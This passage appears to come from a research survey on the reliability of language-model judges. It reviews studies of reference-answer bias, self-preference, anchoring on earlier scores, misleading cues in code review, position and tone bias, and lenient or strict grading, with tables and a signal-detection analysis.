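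The paper concludes that even strong judges often fail this test and that larger models are no safer. That is fair for most of the 13 models it tested, but not for GPT-5, the newest, which lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with either kind of swap. Training to reason at length may partly explain GPT-5's small losses. On SciQ with random swaps, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its "thinking" version lost 13.8. However, the smaller Qwen-3-4B lost 40.0 points even in its thinking version.

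Outside this test, distrusting a false reference can be useful, because it may expose a faulty answer key. The same distrust is a nuisance when the key is right. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) had to tell its judges that the problem and the answer key were guaranteed to be correct, because otherwise they criticised the problem itself.

Judges can also follow a supplied solution too closely. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked physics answers written by GPT-3.5. In one condition, they marked against a false solution that differed slightly from the correct one. On five of the longer questions, all five models gave zero to answers that a human marker had given full marks. The random swaps in Lee and colleagues' test, by contrast, were often absurd. A judge may accept a subtly wrong reference even if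 it would resist an absurd one, and subtle errors are more likely to occur by accident in real marking.

Even a correct reference can lead a judge to mark down correct work. In the physics study, giving the models the right solution reduced the number of wrong answers they passed. But the number of fully correct answers that all five models marked as zero rose from 9 to 12, because the physics was right but the form differed from the solution's. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) similarly found that judges that grade only by a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out.

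### Does a judge favour its own work?

A judge that marks work against its own answer will naturally rate its own work highly. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than the quality deserves. This bias is hard to establish, because a model that picks its own answer over a rival's 90% of the time may simply write better answers.

Researchers deal with this by using a separate standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts a trusted "gold" judgment of that answer. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) uses human preferences, and counts a judge as biased if it is more confident in answers from its own family of models than those preferences justify.

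*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the team took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other models rank an answer 4.2 on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is 1.2 places. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

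All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answer higher than outsiders did | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer | Its score for its own answer minus outsiders' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
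| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

The columns differ because they measure different things. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the outsiders also ranked its answers best overall. They gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, so the largest bias Opus could have shown was about one place, and it showed 0.97. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the outsiders did but still ranked them higher, presumably because it scored everyone harshly.

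The bias appears even when the judge isn't told which answer is its own. Labelling every answer with its author reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left it about the same, at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to features such as style, formatting and habits of reasoning. The model may also have a view about the best treatment, which it recommends in its answer and looks for when grading. That would be the problem in the four-case table. Their method cannot separate these two explanations. It also cannot show who was right, because the doctors' own review of the answers was incomplete.

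A different control gives a much smaller effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and then had to choose between it and a better one. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may vote for its own answer only because it can't tell which is better. So they replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally poor one and asked again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

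Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems a 32.9% chance of being the better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. The remaining bias was more pronounced in larger models. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own failed programs a 25.8% chance, 10.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' failed programs. The other model's answer could contain a different mistake from the judge's, which might inflate the difference, but the results were consistent when the team compared only answers with matching mistakes.

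*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found no significant self-preference among its ten judges on any criterion after controlling for quality. Before that control, Kimi K2.6 had seemed the most biased, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older and smaller models, often on questions with a definite answer, and their control removes errors that the judge would make about anyone's work. Ansari and colleagues tested current models on open-ended advice, which leaves more room for a judge's own taste, and their measure counts any view that the judge doesn't share with the others. For a proof or a program, the larger danger is probably that the judge can't recognise the mistake at all. It would be unwise to let a model grade its own written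 review or literature summary.

### How people handle the same problem

Human evaluators also use their own answer as a standard, at least when they have one. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a chatbot did better on difficult exam questions than either the people or the chatbot did alone. People who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and people who sent no messages did best. This doesn't fit the original explanation, which was that people had questioned the chatbot skilfully.

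Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. They infer this from the message counts, which could also reflect easy questions needing less discussion. But their explanation fits the results of a second task in the same experiment, where people had too little time to read the story they were asked about, so they couldn't know the answer, and the number of messages made no difference.

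This strategy works while people and models know different things. A person who follows it corrects the model only on questions where they know more than the model does, and those questions become rarer as models improve.

The team's own experiment tested evaluators who had little knowledge to rely on. The team hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option, then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

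Participants answered 73% of the questions correctly with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. They had no firm answer of their own, so they had adopted the model's as the standard and checked the evidence against it.

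## How far do earlier scores, labels and descriptions move the verdict?

A judge's prompt often contains more than the work and the instructions. It may include the last draft's score, a label from another program, a report from a checking tool or a note about the author. Any of these can cause anchoring, in which a number or label seen beforehand pulls a later judgement towards it. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Their estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

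### A random score from an earlier draft

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on eight models. The researchers used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, all written by GPT-5.2: five summaries, five code reviews, five creative pieces and five factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality, but they did not tell the judges this.

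The team attempted 192,000 evaluations and got usable scores from 185,271. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower in the third condition than in the first, and these drops were larger than chance differences between texts would explain.

| Judge | Change in score (0–5 scale) | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
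| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The last two changes in acceptance could be due to chance. The effect did not consistently shrink as model size increased. The smallest Llama model moved much more than the two larger ones.

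Scores for code reviews fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three categories. This is mildly reassuring for technical work, but the result comes from only five texts, and the models differed more on code reviews than on any other category.

The size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one creative piece, GPT-4.1 gave a score starting with 5 about 93% of the time when it saw no metadata. With an earlier score in the prompt, it almost always gave a score starting with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like generally lower scoring of work that had failed before than a pull towards the earlier number.

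On one of the summaries, the earlier score did affect the verdict. GPT-4.1 gave this summary an average of 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 when the prompt included earlier scores, which averaged 2.48. Giving three quarters of the weight to the model's own score and one quarter to the earlier score would produce about 3.8. Each extra point in the earlier score also raised the verdict by about 0.27, which fits the same weighting.

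All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score would pull a weak draft up.

### Successive drafts

That summary shows what can go wrong when one model reviews successive drafts. The same text passes with a score of 4.25 and fails with 3.82. If the system returns each failed draft to its author with the score attached, that score also pulls down the next draft's score, however much the draft has improved. The author may then change things that were already good enough. Unlike the attachment to its own answers in the latitude experiment, this effect doesn't require the judge to recognise the earlier score as its own.

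Taking an earlier score into account can still be reasonable, because a real score usually contains some information about the work. If two reviewers are equally reliable and make independent errors, the average of their scores has about 30% less error than either score alone. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores can help human raters whose own scores are erratic. Their judges could not know that the earlier scores were random, so giving them some weight was not in itself unreasonable. But the experiment shows that a score given after seeing an earlier one cannot be treated as an independent opinion.

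An earlier score is less useful once the text has been revised, because it describes the old draft and the author may have fixed exactly what lowered it. If the same model gave both scores, they are also likely to have similar errors, so combining them partly counts one opinion twice. A list of the faults found in the last draft would probably be more useful, because the judge can check whether each one is still there.

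### Wrong labels, and warnings to ignore them

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested the effect of labels on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted 441 samples into three classes, and an older model, Llama 3 8B, had classified about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged the samples again.

On the 222 samples that the older model had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it saw only the message and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label, a 48% reduction. Even without seeing the older model's label, GPT-4.1 repeated its mistake on 65.8% of these samples. Much of the agreement between two judges can therefore come from hard or ambiguous cases.

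The older model had got the other 219 samples right, and for these the researchers supplied a wrong label of their own. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label on 17, or about 10%, of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without a label.

The team tried two additions to the prompt, one asking for a step-by-step analysis and the other telling the judge to disregard earlier scores and revision data. They tested these with scores on only one summary, and neither reduced the total effect. The verdict fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the verdict from following the size of the earlier score, but the mere presence of the metadata still lowered the verdict.

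The warning worked better on the messaging data. Accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, and the model changed only 7 of 163 correct judgements to match that label. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy still fell by 5.5 points. These tests cover one model, so they don't establish which kinds of task a warning helps with. Leaving irrelevant scores and labels out of the prompt is simpler and more certain than adding a warning.

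### Who wrote the code, and what the prompt asks for

Software review gives a judge many such cues. They can change how well the judge tells faulty programs from sound ones or how readily it flags any program, and it helps to separate these two effects. A judge that flags 60% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones discriminates fairly well. If a cue raises those figures to 75% and 35%, the judge catches more faulty programs only because it flags more programs of both kinds.

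Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured both in a June study of eight models. They used 435 C and C++ functions with a known security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts, and changed only the text around the code. Each cue had a reassuring version and an alarming one. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of replacing the reassuring version with the alarming one.

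| Cue | Judge | Change in flawed functions flagged | Change in harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdict: "vulnerable" instead of "safe" | Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| | GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Author: new junior developer instead of principal security engineer | Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
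| Stakes: a security breach instead of delays from false alarms | GPT-5.2 | +21.5 | +21.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 | +20.6 |

The two columns are nearly the same in every row. Across all 48 combinations of model and cue, each extra point in the share of flawed functions flagged came with 0.99 extra points in the share of harmless functions flagged. The cues changed how readily the models flagged code but barely changed their ability to find flaws. When given an explicit earlier verdict that the code was vulnerable, GPT-5.2 went against it and flagged fewer functions of both kinds.

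The models could hardly tell flawed functions from sound ones to begin with, so a misleading cue had little accuracy to reduce. Half of the functions were flawed, and so were only 49% to 55% of the ones the models flagged, which is about what guessing would give. On code that a judge understands well, a misleading cue might reduce its accuracy more, or might have less effect altogether. The second seems more likely, because earlier verdicts moved the models by an average of 16.8 points on flaws that require following the program's logic, but by 10.5 points on flaws with a recognisable pattern.

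A cue like authorship could be legitimate evidence, since new developers may well make more mistakes. Shahriar and colleagues answer that the cue would then justify a closer look at the code, which should not produce more false alarms when the code is harmless. The models' explanations support this. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 correctly called a function vulnerable only after reading that a security expert had written it. Counting verdicts alone would record all nine as successes, but the model's explanation named the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five.

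Averages can also hide an effect. When the code was attributed to a junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" on 12 flawed functions and from "vulnerable" to "safe" on 15. These changes mostly cancel out, so the table shows little effect from the author.

The wording of the task was the only influence that moved all eight models in the expected direction. A reminder that recognising safe code prevents delays lowered detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while a warning about the cost of a breach left it almost unchanged. Review instructions might therefore do more damage by mentioning the benefits of quick approval than by stressing the dangers of a breach.

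### Reports from checking tools

An earlier verdict gives the judge nothing to check, but a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can make specific claims. For example, it might report that line 11 checks a value before the code uses it. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao studied how models treat such claims. They gave eleven model set-ups C and C++ functions in pairs, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from an analyser they had built. Some notes were true, while others contained false assurances that a missing check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Reading the function was enough to disprove the false notes.

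The models responded very differently to the two kinds of false note. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 64% of flawed functions when given false assurances, down from 75% when given true notes about the same operations. It correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions when given false alarms, up from 67% when given true notes. The false alarms apparently directed the model to the right line, where it found the check. It disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers, but only 28% of the false assurances.

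Liu and Gao then registered a prediction internally and tested it on seven new models. False assurances again moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did. They significantly reduced detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven set-ups.

This qualifies the June result. Whether the model checked a note's claim depended partly on whether the note called the code correct or flawed. If notes only shifted the model's threshold for reporting a flaw, false assurances and false alarms should have been about equally persuasive. When asked separately to verify each claim, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect both. The assurances seem to have stopped it from using this ability. It remains somewhat uncertain how much the model's overall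 ability to tell flawed functions from repaired ones suffers, because false assurances accompanied only flawed functions and false alarms only repaired ones.

Verifying the notes separately also helped deepseek-chat. One request checked the notes against the code, and the next showed the judge which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could also be chance.

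True notes added 2 points to accuracy overall. A judge that uses an analyser this way risks a wrong assurance for very little benefit, unless something checks the assurances first.

### Labels on unchanged code

A description can also favour one of two competing programs. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) attached notes to the first program in each pair without changing the code. They then swapped the programs, so that the note sometimes favoured the correct one and sometimes the wrong one. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, when it compared solutions to programming problems. The last column is the average of the two before it.

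| Note on the first program | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| An extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The notes changed which program the model preferred by a huge margin and left its average accuracy almost where it was. This model was close to guessing, but the same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, which was better at the task. Its average was 71.5% without a note and 71.1% with the "refined" label. (Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, so its figures are less dependable.)

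To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested a GPT model only on correct programs, and the label raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 89.2%. They rightly treat the rise as evidence of bias, though a test limited to correct programs makes the label appear to improve judging.

Changing the code without changing what the program does can have similar effects. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Moon and colleagues in which redundant code swayed LLM judges, and Liu and Gao cite a study of vulnerability detection in which small changes of this kind altered verdicts. If the verdict on a program's correctness changes while its behaviour stays the same, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This shows that the judge is unreliable on that program, but not why. Redundant code might hide a fault from the judge, or it might make the judge stricter or more lenient.

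### Does the order still matter?

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. It arises when a judge compares two pieces of work, such as two candidate repairs for the same bug, rather than grading one alone. The usual test is to swap the two and count how often the verdict changes. But judges also change some verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice, so a fair measure has to subtract those changes.

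In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did this in October for 439 pairs of answers on topics from programming to role play.

| Judge | Verdicts changed after a swap | Verdicts changed on a plain repeat | Due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
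| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 points |

By this measure, position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges. In July, however, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reported that reversing the order still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts.

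The two findings are compatible. MiniMax-M2.7 was not among the judges in the October study, and the July audit used LLMBar, 419 pairs designed to be difficult for judges. Its 14.7% is also a raw figure, which includes verdicts that would have changed on a repeat in the same order. Qwen3.8-27B had almost the same raw figure in the October study, and more than half of it was inconsistency. Yang and colleagues used a setting that makes answers less random, but the October study did the same for Qwen3.8-27B, which still changed 9% of its verdicts on a repeat. MiniMax-M2.7 may therefore have little position bias, or a good deal on hard pairs. Either way, a user who asks it once gets a verdict that the opposite order might have reversed.

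Smaller judges remain more prone to position effects. In the July audit, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues also found position effects of 8 to 24 points in all eight "typed decision models" they tested. These models are a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Averaging the probabilities from both orders of the options cancels the bias, but requires running the model twice.

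### Length and tone

Verbosity bias originally meant a preference for longer answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo still showed it in the October tests, where padding the worse of two answers lowered its accuracy from 86% to 72%. Padding the worse answer did not mislead the 2026 judges, but padding the better one lowered their typical accuracy from 97% to 85%. In the July audit, MiniMax's models still had a verbosity bias of roughly 13%, compared with 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss the newer bias against padding, because a judge with that bias still picks the better answer.

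Tone has a much larger effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the typical accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. Some of that drop may be reasonable, because both answers in these pairs reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an angry or fearful rewrite can easily spoil. There would be less reason to consider tone when judging only whether a proof is correct, but Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers.

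## Does a single judge lean toward passing or failing work?

Labels and earlier scores can make a judge stricter or more lenient, but judges can also lean toward passing or failing work when the prompt contains only the work and the instructions. Studies seem to disagree about the direction. Some found judges that approve most wrong answers, while others found judges that reject a large share of correct programs.

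### Fourteen lenient judges

The best-known evidence of leniency comes from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, such as pointing out a mistake or suggesting a fix. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid.

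Human experts labelled all 5,973 feedback items from six of the models and found 453 invalid. Of these, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback.

This weakness has little effect on overall accuracy, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a program that approved everything.

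Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, less than any other.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that judges were more lenient than strict. In 14 of its 20 settings, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Its two strongest judges, a Gemini and a Claude Opus model, rejected under 5% of correct answers whenever they could read the other models' arguments. They rejected more only when they had no arguments to read and relied on their own solutions.

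### Strict judges of correct code

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, found the opposite, a lean toward failing correct work. They gave three models a task description and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the description. The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three standard sets of programming tasks. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when also asked to explain it, and 11.0% when asked to explain and repair any fault.

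That study used only correct programs, so it could not show whether the longer prompts also helped the models catch faults. In March 2026, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested this on five models by pairing each correct program with a faulty one. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of correct HumanEval programs that the judge rejected, and the second is the share of faulty ones that it passed.

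| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

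Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest. But with the longest prompt it also rejected nearly all of the 19 faulty programs it had passed with the shortest.

The rates vary between studies. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 73.8% in the 2026 study, although it had to give only a verdict in both.

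The longer prompts required the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not have influenced the verdict, and the effect must have come from the instructions themselves. The longest prompt gave further steps only for a "no" answer, which may have suggested to the model that a fault was likely.

The models' reasons for rejecting correct code mostly concerned what the program did, and seldom its style. In 48.2% of 4,190 such explanations, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1% they relied on a requirement missing from the description, in 13.2% they claimed a boundary error (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and in 11.7% they misread the description.

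Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In these cases, GPT-4o had usually rejected a program that its explanation described as correct, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash had usually passed a program that its explanation described as faulty.

### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, helps reconcile these results. In this theory, a judge scores each item by how faulty it looks and fails every item that scores above a threshold. Faulty items score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of correct items. The judge's ability is the distance between the two averages. Lowering the threshold makes the judge stricter without improving its ability. Alarming cues had much the same effect in the code-review tests.

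Both quantities follow from two rates. Let *F* be the share of faulty work that the judge rejects and *C* the share of correct work that it rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then

ability = *z*(*F*) − *z*(*C*)

lean = −[*z*(*F*) + *z*(*C*)] / 2.

An ability of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing. A positive lean means the judge is lenient, and a negative lean means it is strict. Applying these formulas to the published rates gives these results.

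| Judge and task | Correct work accepted | Faulty work rejected | Ability | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Singapore judge, at 96% and 25% | 96.0% | 25.0% | 1.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same feedback | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code, verdict only | 73.8% | 97.6% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code, with repair | 64.0% | 99.4% | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code, verdict only | 42.7% | 82.9% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
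| Llama 3.1 8B, code, with repair | 15.9% | 93.9% | 0.5 | −1.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as much invalid feedback as the typical judge because it was stricter; its ability was the same. Asking for a repair also made both code judges stricter and changed their ability much less. Claude's small gain in ability comes from three programs, since it passed four faulty ones with the short prompt and one with the long prompt. The formulas also assume that the two groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, so small differences between these figures mean little.

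"Lenient" and "strict" also mean different things in the two kinds of study. Most of the valid feedback in the Singapore study criticised a program, so passing it meant agreeing that the program had a fault. In the code studies, failing a program meant reporting a fault. A model that finds fault with code too readily would make both errors, approving false criticisms and rejecting correct programs. Neither study tested this explanation, but it means the two results may conflict even less than the signs in the table suggest.

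### What a verdict is worth

A user usually wants to know how much of the work that passed is correct. This depends on the judge's two rates and on how much of all the judged work is correct.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct work and rejects 25% of faulty work, and receives 1,000 items, half of them correct. It passes 480 of the 500 correct items and 375 of the 500 faulty ones. The passed pile is 480 / 855, or about 56%, correct, which is only slightly better than the original 50%. If 800 of the items are correct, the judge passes 768 of those and 150 faulty ones, so the passed pile is about 84% correct.

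The table compares this judge with a strict one that has GPT-4o's rates on HumanEval when asked for a repair.

| Judge | Correct share of the pool | Correct share of the passed pile | Faulty share of the failed pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (accepts 96% of correct work, rejects 25% of faulty work) | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| Lenient | 80% | 84% | 61% |
| Strict (accepts 27% of correct work, rejects 100% of faulty work) | 50% | 100% | 58% |
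| Strict | 80% | 100% | 25% |

A pass from the lenient judge is weak evidence that the work is correct, but a fail is informative when faulty work is common. The strict judge's passes are reliable, but when 80% of the work is correct, three quarters of its rejections are mistakes.

*ProofPatch* (2026) tested a judge on mathematical statements translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The judge had to flag translations that changed the meaning. It caught 87% of the unfaithful translations and passed about 80% of the faithful ones, so it didn't strongly favor passing or failing work. In the largest group of statements, 90.5% of its flags were right, but among graduate-level statements only 51.3% were. The graduate-level group may have contained a smaller share of unfaithful translations, or its translations may have been harder to judge.

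The lenient judge is also a poor instrument for comparing two sources of work. It passes 85.5% of the items when half are correct and 91.8% when 80% are correct, so a 30-point difference in quality appears as a 6-point difference in pass rate. Jain and colleagues correct for this with the equation

pass rate = *g* × *A* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *F*),

where *g* is the correct share of the pool and *A* is the judge's acceptance rate on correct work. For the lenient judge, this rearranges to *g* = (pass rate − 0.75) / 0.21. Dividing by 0.21 turns a one-point error in the pass rate into an error of nearly five points in *g*, so the correction needs a good deal of data.

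The team fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 sources of feedback at once, using expert labels for five of the sources. The largest error in the estimated quality of a source was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The method assumes that a judge's two rates stay the same across sources. It corrects only the estimate for the whole pool and cannot identify which items the judge got wrong.

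### Making a judge less strict

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen wrote two prompts that dropped the request for a repair. In the first, the model has to list what the description requires and then check the code against each item. In the second, it has to summarise what the program should do, describe separately what the code does, and compare the two point by point.

The comparison prompt raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs from 52.4% to 85.4%. Across the three models and three sets of tasks, acceptance rose in seven of nine cases, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The checklist prompt was less dependable, raising GPT-4o's acceptance to 72.0% on HumanEval but lowering it from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP.

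These tests again used only correct programs, so they cannot show whether the new prompts improved the models' ability or just made them more lenient.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested a check that uses evidence from running the code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a repair, the system runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The outcome determines what happens to the verdict:

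- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the repair was unnecessary, and the system changes the verdict to a pass.
- If the original passes and the repair fails, the system also changes the verdict to a pass.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the system goes back to the benchmark's own tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, showing it the tests that failed.

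Averaged over the five models, this reduced the share of correct programs they rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of faulty programs they passed rose only slightly in most cases. For example, GPT-4o's share rose from 0% to 1.8% on HumanEval.

This check adds information, unlike a change of threshold. But much of that information comes from the benchmark's tests, and a team with good tests could run them without a judge. The check did less well on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow. A research paper or a proof usually has no such tests.

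Lenient judges need the opposite correction, a rule that makes the panel stricter. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges were lenient. Rejecting any item that at least four judges had rejected raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. This rule still cannot catch an error that fewer than four judges notice.

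### Judging proofs

Instructions also change how readily models accept proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) had six models judge olympiad solutions that human experts had already graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's acceptance rate on correct proofs and its rejection rate on faulty ones, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over three prompts.

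One prompt, which demanded strict step-by-step checking, made the models reject many more correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell the most, by 27.3%. The researchers suggest that a judge checking one step at a time may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap.

This strictness also arises because each step in a proof is another chance for the judge to reject correct work by mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, and passes a proof only if it accepts every step, it would pass a correct ten-step proof only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

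The smaller models in the study were more likely to accept flawed proofs. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated an invalid argument and approved it. In another, it filled in the missing part of the proof and gave the author credit for it. One of the team's new prompts uses this second habit by telling the model to try to repair the proof and to fail any proof that needs real repair.

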